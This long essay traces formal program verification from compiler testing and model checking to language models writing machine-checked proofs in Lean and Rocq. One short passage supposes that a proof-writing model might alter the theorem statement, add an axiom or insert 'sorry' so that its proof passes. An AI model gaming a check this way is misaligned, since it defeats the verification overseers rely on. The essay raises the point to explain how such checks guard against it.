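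Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, gave this kind of proof a demanding test. Their program, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

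Csmith also found errors in CompCert, but they were in places the proof did not cover. Some were in the unproved code that reads C source files. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor had left out that limit. After the developers fixed the known problems, Csmith could find no more wrong code. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the testing team's conclusion that CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying. The bugs they had found in the optimising stages of every other compiler were absent from CompCert. This is unusually good evidence for verification, because the testers were trying to break CompCert too, and the same test had broken all of its competitors.

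### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) had argued thirty years before these results that program verification was "bound to fail". Perlis was the participant at the Rome conference who believed that well-chosen tests could settle correctness. The paper held that a proof on paper does little to convince mathematicians, who come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, published in 1879, stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

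They argued that nobody would do any of this for a program proof, because the proof would be long, dull and specific to one program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier, gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and can only take the result on faith.

They were right that nobody would read such proofs. The usual reply is that people don't need to, because the social process can focus on the proof assistant's kernel and the specification. Many people have read these kernels and relied on them for decades. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used Rocq to check a complete proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe had given a faulty proof. Part of the original argument still holds, because trust depends on people reading something, but they have much less to read.

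De Millo and colleagues also claimed that verifying any system large enough to be useful was basically impossible. seL4 and CompCert are counterexamples, though both are small compared with the millions of lines in a phone's operating system. A more durable objection was that real programs keep changing, and verifying a changed program might be no easier than starting again. Klein and colleagues found that this depends on the change. They designed and wrote a simple new system call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. But another feature, which affected under 5 percent of the code, broke so many invariants that the proof took another person-year, or about 17 percent of the original effort.

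Someone also has to write the specification, turning an informal wish into a formal statement. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that this step can't be formal, and that programmers revise the specification and the program together, so that one is no longer an independent check on the other. This happened with seL4, where the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification. Klein and colleagues point out in its defence that this specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes are easier to see. That defence seems reasonable for a kernel, but it would be much weaker for an example De Millo and colleagues gave, the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates.

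Finally, they warned that designers who believe a program can't fail may leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did. They called this the "Titanic effect" and cited the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

Hoare later came to agree partly with the critics. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it his "basic mistake" to have set proof against testing, when each supports the other. He had also expected deadly accidents to make companies take up verification, but companies became interested because of hackers, who exploit flaws that no reasonable set of tests would reach.

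### Programs and physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He argued that the word "program" can mean either an abstract structure, about which people can prove theorems, or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Nobody can prove what a physical machine will do, because that depends on facts that people can only learn from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

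Ten researchers wrote an angry letter to the journal, complaining that Fetzer had attacked a parody of their field. They had some grounds, since Hoare had written in 1969 that confidence in a verified program would depend on the reliability of the electronics. But the language of verification makes it easy to confuse a program as a mathematical object with a program running on a machine. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, explained the idea behind the seL4 proof by saying that programs are "just mathematics in the end", which Fetzer denied of programs that run on real machines.

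Fetzer was right about the logic, but it applies to all engineering, including testing, since a chip that passes a test today may fail tomorrow. The practical concern is how often the hardware departs from the model. It very rarely does so for ordinary arithmetic, but the record is worse for secrecy. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secret data from side effects of how processors speed up their work. The models verifiers normally used had omitted those side effects.

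The VIPER microprocessor led to a commercial dispute over the meaning of "proof", which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). British defence researchers designed VIPER in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people. They described the chip at several levels, from a top-level specification down to individual logic gates. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used the HOL proof assistant to prove that the level below the specification agreed with it. She started but did not complete a proof for the next level down. For the remaining links between levels, the designers relied on less formal arguments and on simulation.

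Publicity for VIPER nevertheless presented the design as proven. Cohn warned that a proof could apply only to a model of a chip, not to the chip itself. Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claims of proof were misleading. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

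Some engineers thought Charter's side demanded too much. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that if only machine-checked deductions counted as proofs, most of mathematics would be unproven. His argument resembles that of De Millo and colleagues, but he used it to defend a claim of verification. It would be stronger if buyers had known which steps in the verification were formal. Mathematicians can read a published proof and judge it, but the buyer of a chip usually has to rely on the word "proven".

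### Where bugs remain in verified systems

For "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines fail. The team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

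Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One of them prevented a server from restarting after it had crashed while writing its log. Three bugs were in the specifications, which allowed behaviour that users would not want. The last two were in verification tools, one of which could report that a program had passed when the underlying prover had crashed.

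Fonseca's team found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Unverified distributed systems regularly have protocol bugs, which are among the hardest to find by testing. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern matches the results of testing CompCert with Csmith. The team also built a tool to test the parts that the proofs take for granted, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. For someone who already has a verified system, those parts are probably the best place to focus testing.

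## How programs and designs are checked automatically

Few software companies could devote 11 person-years to proving 8,700 lines of code correct, as the seL4 team did. Automatic methods leave most of that labour to a computer, but some can handle only small models, some raise false alarms, and some miss errors that take many steps to appear.

### Model checking

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented model checking in the early 1980s. In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes the original 1981 argument that proof construction is "unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems". A concurrent system does several things at once, and if it has a finite number of possible states, a computer can examine all of them.

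Suppose two programs share a printer, and a flag shows whether it is free or taken. Each program waits until it sees that the flag is free, then sets it to "taken" and prints, then sets it back to "free" and waits again. A state of this system consists of each program's position (waiting, about to set the flag, or printing) and the flag's value, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The specification is that both programs never print at once. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, it reads

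G ¬(printing₁ ∧ printing₂)

where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model checker starts with both programs waiting and the flag free. It works out every state that one step can lead to, then every state one step beyond those, and so on. After four steps it finds a violation:

1. Program 1 sees that the flag is free.
2. Program 2 sees that the flag is free.
3. Program 1 sets the flag to "taken" and prints.
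4. Program 2 sets the flag to "taken" and prints.

Testers might run the programs for months without hitting this timing. The programmer can fix the design by combining the look and the setting into one step that nothing can interrupt. The system then has only three reachable states. The checker can visit all three and report that the specification holds.

Temporal logic can also express that something will eventually happen. "Program 1 eventually prints" is false even in the repaired design, because program 2 might take the printer again every time it becomes free. The counterexample is an endless loop. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) notes that some people use the method just for its counterexamples. This is understandable, since most programs have errors and a failed proof attempt often gives little idea of where they are.

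### State explosion

A system with n two-valued variables has up to 2^n states. Twenty variables give about a million states, which Clarke and colleagues treat as few enough to list one by one. Thirty give about a billion, and 67 give more than 10^20. A computer that visits a billion states a second would need over 3,000 years to visit 10^20. A single 32-bit integer counts as 32 variables, so even a tiny program can have too many states to list.

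Kenneth McMillan realised in 1987 that a checker could work with formulas that describe whole sets of states. With 100 variables, the formula "x₁ is true" describes 2^99 states in three words. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states, calculates a formula for the states reachable from them in one step, and combines the two. It repeats this until the formula stops changing. The formula then describes every reachable state.

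The formulas need a compact form that makes them easy to compare. McMillan used binary decision diagrams, which resemble flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the variables, in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. Take the formula

(a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … ∨ (a₂₀ ∧ b₂₀)

where ∨ means "or". A full table for its 40 variables would have about 10^12 rows. A diagram that asks about each a and its partner b together needs only 42 nodes, but one that asks about all the a's before any of the b's needs about two million.

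The 1992 journal version of *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) includes tests on simple processor pipelines, which are circuits that work on several instructions at once. The largest pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the diagram of possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. Later refinements handled more than 10^120 states.

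The number of states in a system is a poor measure of how hard it is to check, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. The pipelines were very regular, so their diagrams grew only in proportion to the number of bits. Burch and colleagues warned that adding a multiply instruction would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. Dijkstra had used a multiplier to show that exhaustive testing is hopeless, and decision diagrams are also impractical for multipliers, because the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the number of input bits, whatever order it tests them in.

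### Abstract interpretation

Invariants took up most of the effort in the seL4 proof. Cousot (2024) recalls that Radhia Cousot saw Dijkstra invent invariants for programs at a summer school in 1973 and had the idea of calculating them instead. She thought of starting with intervals to make the calculation feasible. She and Patrick Cousot published the general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977.

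An interval analysis runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 1 is between 1 and 11. For subtraction, the rule is

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

because the smallest result comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one. Now consider this program, whose sensor gives readings from 0 to 10:

```
x := sensor reading
y := x
z := 100 / (x − y + 1)
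```

| Expression | Interval | Actual values |
|---|---:|---:|
| x | [0, 10] | 0 to 10 |
| y | [0, 10] | 0 to 10 |
| x − y | [−10, 10] | 0 |
| x − y + 1 | [−9, 11] | 1 |

The last interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because x and y are always equal and the program always divides by 1. The analyser records a separate range for each variable, which loses the fact that x and y are equal.

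Loops need an extra operation called widening. If a loop adds 1 to i, starting from 0, as long as i is below 1,000, an analyser without widening would compute the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on for a thousand rounds. With widening, when the upper end keeps growing, the analyser jumps straight to "0 or more". It then uses the loop's condition to reduce the range to [0, 1000]. Widening ensures that the analysis finishes, but the resulting range is sometimes wider than necessary.

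Every interval includes all the values that can occur, so the method is sound, but it raises false alarms. An analyser could avoid the false alarm above by recording how x and y are related. However, 10,000 variables form about 50 million pairs, whereas their intervals take only 20,000 numbers, so the analyser's designer has to choose which relationships are worth recording. Researchers have since applied the same interval arithmetic to neural networks.

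### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain things like integers and arrays. To verify a program, one uses a solver to search for a counterexample. If none exists, the program is correct as far as the formula describes it.

For example, one can ask whether the sum in binary search can overflow:

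0 ≤ l, l ≤ r, and l + r < 0, in signed 32-bit arithmetic

The formula is satisfiable, and the solver might return l = 1 and r = 2,147,483,647. The solver can also check whether the corrected midpoint, m = l + (r − l) / 2, is ever less than l or greater than r. It returns "unsatisfiable", which rules out both cases for about 2.3 × 10^18 pairs of l and r at once.

A typical solver turns the arithmetic into true-or-false variables for the individual bits and carries, rather than trying the pairs in turn. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that forbids the combination of guesses that caused it, which often eliminates a huge number of other cases. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the size of the formula, but Clarke and colleagues call the improvement on practical problems "phenomenal".

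Solvers also gave model checking a way round decision diagrams. In bounded model checking, the formula describes a run of exactly k steps:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ bad(sₖ)

For the faulty printer design, this formula is unsatisfiable for k = 1, 2 and 3 and satisfiable for k = 4. For one circuit with 9,510 memory elements, the formula had 4 million variables, and a solver found the shortest error, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. When a solver finds no error within a given number of steps, a longer one may still exist. There is always some number of steps after which it is safe to stop, but that number is usually hard to calculate, so engineers mostly use this method to find bugs.

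### What companies did with these methods

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing. The chip used a lookup table in which five entries were wrongly zero. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, and the company began to take formal verification of arithmetic seriously. Bob Bentley of Intel reported in 2001 that formal verification of the Pentium 4 had found over 100 of the almost 8,000 design errors Intel found before manufacture. He thought other checks at that stage would have missed about 20 of those 100. For the later Core i7, Roope Kaivola and colleagues spent some 20 person-years verifying the part that executes instructions, and Intel dropped its usual coverage-driven testing of that part.

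Airbus used abstract interpretation to check the main flight control software of the A340. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page by ENS, the Paris university where the Cousots' group built the tool, Astrée proved in November 2003 that 132,000 lines of C contained no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. It didn't prove that the software flies the aircraft properly, which is much harder to specify.

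Astrée did this well because its designers built it for one family of programs and kept adjusting it to remove false alarms. The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even the small number of alarms it first produced had to be reduced to zero. Any remaining alarm might be a real error, so somebody has to investigate it. The programs also grew, from 130,000 lines for the first version of the A340's primary flight control software to a million for the A380's (Cousot 2007). A successor, AstréeA, targeted 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in which many tasks run concurrently. After four years it could analyse all of them, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a project description from France's research funding agency, ANR.

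Microsoft's problem was device drivers, the programs that operate printers, disks and other hardware. They caused about 85 percent of reported Windows XP crashes, and other companies wrote most of them. Microsoft's driver checker combines model checking with a solver. Suppose a driver contains these lines, and n doesn't change between them:

```
if (n > 0) acquire(lock)
if (n > 0) release(lock)
```

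A driver must never release a lock that it doesn't hold. To check this, the tool first builds a crude model that records only whether the driver holds the lock and allows each "if" to go either way. In this model it finds a run that seems to break the rule by skipping the first line and carrying out the second. A solver compares this run with the real code and finds that n would have to be both positive and not positive, so the error can't happen. The checker adds a true-or-false variable for "n > 0" to the model, and on the next try the rule holds. By 2010 Microsoft's researchers reported that under 4 percent of the tool's alarms were false. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, counts the driver checker among formal methods' "islands of success" but notes that this kind of refinement can go on forever without reaching a proof.

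In all three cases, one specification could be reused many times. The rules of division are the same for every chip, "no run-time errors" applies to any C program, and Microsoft could write its locking rules once for thousands of drivers. Amazon's engineers, however, had to write their own specifications. They used TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing system designs, and its model checker. Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2015 that the checker had found an error in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, that could lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the error, which took at least 35 steps to reach. Engineers needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ well enough to get useful results.

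Code can be faulty even when its design is correct. For a new storage program in its S3 service, Amazon wrote simple reference models and automatically compared the code's behaviour with theirs. James Bornholt and colleagues reported in 2021 that this had kept 16 problems out of production. They did not attempt a full proof. Some teams have moved from TLA+ to P, a language that looks more like ordinary programming. Amazon also uses solvers to check access policies.

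Amazon has had more trouble with Dafny, a language in which programmers write invariants next to their code and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. Donaldson explains that solvers rely on rules of thumb that can be sensitive to the exact form of a formula, so renaming a variable may make a proof fail. Engineers on Amazon's verified authorization software reported that the problem got worse as the code grew and eventually delayed releases.

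### Hoare's question

These successes cover a tiny part of the world's software. By the mid-1990s, the rest also seemed to be more reliable than sceptics had predicted. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of programs. Yet telephone exchanges were now running on tens of millions of lines of code. Donald MacKenzie had found that software errors explained only ten or so of several thousand deaths linked to computers. That was far from the disaster many had predicted, although the count is now thirty years old and leaves out software that correctly followed a bad specification.

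Hoare gave much of the credit to management. Companies made designers defend their work to experienced colleagues before a project could move to its next stage. Testing helped too, but he thought its main value was exposing weaknesses in how a team worked, which the team could then correct. He compared it to quality control in a factory, where a faulty product is a reason to inspect the whole production line.

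He also noticed that most bugs are harmless. Customers use a program in much the same ways every day, so early users run into the troublesome errors quickly. A typical error that turns up later might be so rare that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. If users find 100 errors of this kind each year, the program must contain roughly

100 × 5,000 = 500,000

of them. Correcting 100 a year would take a thousand years to remove a fifth. Hoare concluded that after a certain point it is better to leave such errors alone. This was sensible for telephone exchanges, but it assumes that nobody is looking for rare errors on purpose. An attacker can search for one and then trigger it every day.

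Over-engineering also makes software more reliable. Programmers check for conditions that should never arise, ignore suspicious messages and restart a system when it misbehaves. In one kind of system, programs that looked for implausible data and reset it to safe values raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare pointed out that losing an occasional record this way is acceptable for a telephone exchange but not for air traffic control. Less than 20 percent of the code in a large system runs in normal use, and he suspected that this was partly because of such precautions.

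Hoare argued that programmers had absorbed a great deal of theory without writing proofs. IBM's managers accepted programming without jumps after a theorem showed that any program can be written without them. Research on proof rules gave a reason to prefer such programs, because their proofs are simpler. Hoare said that types and information hiding also owe much to logic. He had spent his career on that theory, so he was not a neutral judge of its influence. His claim is still plausible for types, which compilers check in nearly every large program. It is weaker for information hiding, which Parnas argued for mainly because programs change.

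Hoare wrote that proof had played only a "small direct role" in large-scale programming. The Pentium 4 is a rare case in which that role can be measured. Formal verification found a little over 1 percent of the errors that Intel caught before manufacture, and perhaps a quarter of 1 percent of the total were errors that no other method used at that stage would have found. Those few might have been expensive, as the division bug was, and most software has had far less formal verification than a processor. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to testing programs with random inputs because it found real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code. The history of ordinary software therefore supports abstraction, testing and careful management much more strongly than it supports proof, except where a mistake is very expensive or someone is trying to cause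 one.

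## How language models write proofs that a small program checks

Proof has stayed rare in ordinary software mainly because it takes so much skilled labour. Language models can now do a large part of that labour. They make many mistakes, but the kernel of a proof assistant checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, so a mistake only wastes some computing time.

### The propose-and-check loop

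Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in the early 2010s. Suppose we want a proof that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. Lean defines addition so that n + 0 is n, but the version with the zero in front needs an argument. A model might first propose this:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line is the statement. The second is a tactic that works when the two sides are equal by definition. Here they aren't, so Lean returns an error. An ordinary program adds the error to the model's input and runs the model again. The next attempt might use induction:

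```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The "zero" line handles n = 0. The "succ" line handles n = k + 1. It regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1, then uses "ih", the claim for k, to replace 0 + k with k. Lean accepts the proof and the loop stops.

In 2023, an early system called Baldur sent the checker's errors back to a language model. WWLP's *Researchers at UMass Amherst bring bug-free software one step closer* reports that the existing tool Thor could prove 57 percent of theorems alone and 65.7 percent together with Baldur. Later, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". By August 2026, agents were working for days with only occasional guidance.

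The models have improved partly because the checker can also help train them. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that an AI system can learn to write better Lean by trial and error. Lean checks each attempt automatically, so nobody has to grade it.

The checker also makes a writer with a low success rate useful. If each attempt has a chance p of being a valid proof, independently of the others, then the chance of getting at least one in N attempts is

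1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 1 percent, at least one of 500 attempts succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Without a checker, someone would have to find a correct proof among hundreds of plausible attempts. Mathematicians had this problem in 1908, when a large prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect proofs in the first year.

### Why an unreliable writer does no harm

A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, whether an expert, a language model or a random process produced it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent has to try again. CompCert uses the same method to assign registers, with unverified code proposing an assignment and a verified checker accepting or rejecting it.

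This works only if the statement stays fixed while the model writes the proof. A model that can edit the statement might make it easier to prove. It might also add a convenient axiom or use Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a gap in an unfinished proof. So the final check, which ordinary programs can do, should confirm that the statement is unchanged and that the proof uses only standard axioms and contains no placeholders.

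The guarantee covers the program or theorem described in the statement, not the weights of the model that wrote the proof. A model that produces a correct proof may still delete the wrong folder when used as an agent. However, the loop could produce proofs about the software that contains such a model.

### Proofs about compiled code

The largest result for ordinary software comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Theorem, a program verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

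All 123 libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library. Claude turned the conditions for passing these tests into formal statements about compiled programs, then wrote proofs in Rocq. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement for each of 239 entry points is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a negligible fraction of them.

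The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. In another, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude patched the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the patched code.

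These proofs cover binaries for RISC-V, a type of processor, running under a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs as a single thread and includes all its library code in one file. Most phones and servers use other types of processor, so they run different binaries from the ones in the proofs. The proofs also don't cover bugs caused by two threads interfering with each other. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing would still satisfy the specification.

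The 239 entry points are all successes, so they don't show how often Claude fails. Anthropic is also releasing specifications for targets that it could not prove, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. It has invited others to check the work, which matters because Anthropic sells the model and helped choose the targets.

In a different project, an agent wrote the program as well as the proof. It built an interpreter for the basic RISC-V instruction set, a program that carries out RISC-V instructions one at a time on another machine. People supplied the requirements, and the agent did the rest. It first separated the code that reads input and writes output from the code that only calculates. For the calculations, it wrote formal specifications, programs in Rocq's own language and proofs that the programs met the specifications, then translated the programs into ordinary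 code. It covered all 47 instructions. The input and output code had no proof, much like the unverified connecting code where Fonseca's team found most of its bugs.

### Fermat and Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project in 2024 to write the proof in Lean, and people expected it to take years.

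Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was not new. They also built on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and on work from Buzzard's project.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. On the fifth morning of the run, the agents' plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish one major ingredient, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it that evening.

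The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that records each theorem as a node in a network, linked to the theorems it depends on. An agent could use the network to decide what to prove next, and search plain-English descriptions for results to reuse. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. A sound checker would reject any proof of a false statement, but checking first could keep agents from wasting days looking for one.

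The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the proof's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches the one in Mathlib. Buzzard said the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

A few months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture from 1859 that would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he supplied about 17 million lines of Lean in place of a traditional proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

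For now, confidence in the result comes mostly from the checker, because nobody can read 17 million lines, which is 850 times the length of the proof that De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer taking on faith. But people may eventually be able to read the argument. Alpöge expected others to simplify it enormously, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

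### What the proofs cost

Some of these projects have figures that we can set beside earlier ones:

| Work | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---:|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 lines of proof | 11 person-years, plus 9 on reusable tools |
| CompCert | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | 3 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days, about 6 billion output tokens |
| No-crash proofs | 180 million lines | a few weeks |
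| Textbook translation | 1,276 statements | about 2 person-days |

The figure of 180 million lines comes from *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof, for a much weaker property. The computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem took only about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Lines of proof are a bad measure of how much has been proved, because proofs about machine code are long and models write verbosely.

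The cost of the Fermat run is hard to estimate because it used an internal research model, which has no list price. At an assumed $25 per million output tokens, 6 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The agents also reread their earlier work, and that input could add a great deal. Failed attempts and staff time would be extra.

The textbook translation is a closer comparison. Theorem had AI translate all the statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. This took about two person-days of human work. The company estimates that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, but nobody did the manual version. The task also suits a model unusually well, because the original specifies exactly what each statement has to mean.

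Inc. Russia has the most direct comparison, but gives few details. It reports that a tool built by Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months, or 1.25 person-years. The gap is large even if the earlier team did considerably more.

The main unknown about the no-crash proofs is how much human labour they took. Anthropic's post names 15 people. If they had all worked on it full time for four weeks, that would be about 14 person-months, which is still little for 123 libraries. But some of the components the proofs rely on may be older, and the total should then include the work of building them.

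I think the safest conclusion from these numbers is that writing a proof for a given statement now takes much less work, though we can't yet reliably say by what factor. The work of deciding what to prove has not fallen nearly as much.

### Choosing what to prove

Suppose a bank wants a verified program for moving money between two accounts. The specification might require that the sum of the balances stay the same. A program that does nothing satisfies this, and so does one that moves the money the wrong way. A model could write either program with a correct proof, and the kernel would accept the proof. Running the loop more times wouldn't help, because the kernel has nothing to compare the specification with.

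A specification can also be empty. Every program satisfies "If the balance is both positive and negative, the transfer succeeds", because no balance is both. The contradiction is easy to spot in one line but much harder to spot when it comes from combining twenty assumptions.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much depends on having the right statement to prove. It used 21 known logic bugs from four software projects. A logic bug is one in which a program breaks a rule about how it should behave. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unfixed source code, and it tried to find inputs that triggered each bug. One method was to attempt an informal proof, without a proof assistant, that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude found 8 of the 21 bugs this way when it had to infer the rules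 from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the relevant rule. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

Part of that improvement is artificial. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so supplying it also gave a hint about where to look, which a developer with an unknown bug wouldn't have. A developer who had written down all of the program's rules in advance would still get most of the benefit, but few projects have such a list. Lean (2026) notes that programmers who write unsafe Rust record the conditions for its safety only in comments, which a proof assistant can't use. Google engineers are working on a way to write those conditions in a form that Lean can check.

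The successes so far have mostly used specifications that already existed. The no-crash proofs took theirs from fuzz tests, and mathematicians have agreed for generations on how to state the theorems of Fermat and Riemann. Most business software has no such specification. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) points out that it is harder to define "correct" for a social media service than for a theorem.

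AI can also draft specifications, and the agent that built the RISC-V interpreter wrote its own. But if the same misunderstanding gets into both the program and the specification, the proof will still succeed. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security.

A good remedy for an instruction set is an official formal description that people maintain separately from any implementation, and RISC-V has one. The Ethereum Foundation describes Lean proofs that check parts of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly, against this official description. A reader still has to trust the tools that translated the description and SP1's rules into Lean, and to agree with what the theorems state.

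CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean, applies the same idea to testing models. For each problem, the model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one prepared by CLEVER's designers. This measures skill at writing specifications well, but it doesn't help a programmer who has no correct specification to compare against.

The program that people run can also differ from the one that was proved correct. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype generates cryptographic evidence that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the design exists as a paper, a Lean version and running code. Its developers don't promise that the three match, so someone has to review the Lean statements by hand.

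Definitions need the same care in mathematics. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company Axiom has turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Thousands of results share its definitions. If one definition differs slightly from the one mathematicians mean, every proof that uses it may be valid but about the wrong object.

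### Keeping proofs up to date

Changes to a program can break its proof, as the seL4 team found, but so can changes to the prover. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof because its rules of thumb had changed. Ochem knew how to repair the proof but had put it off for years, since the work would take several days and the code was already correct.

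Ochem eventually gave the job to an AI agent. The task suits an agent because the specification already exists and the old annotations explain much of the reasoning. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, so he has a stake in proofs becoming easier to maintain.

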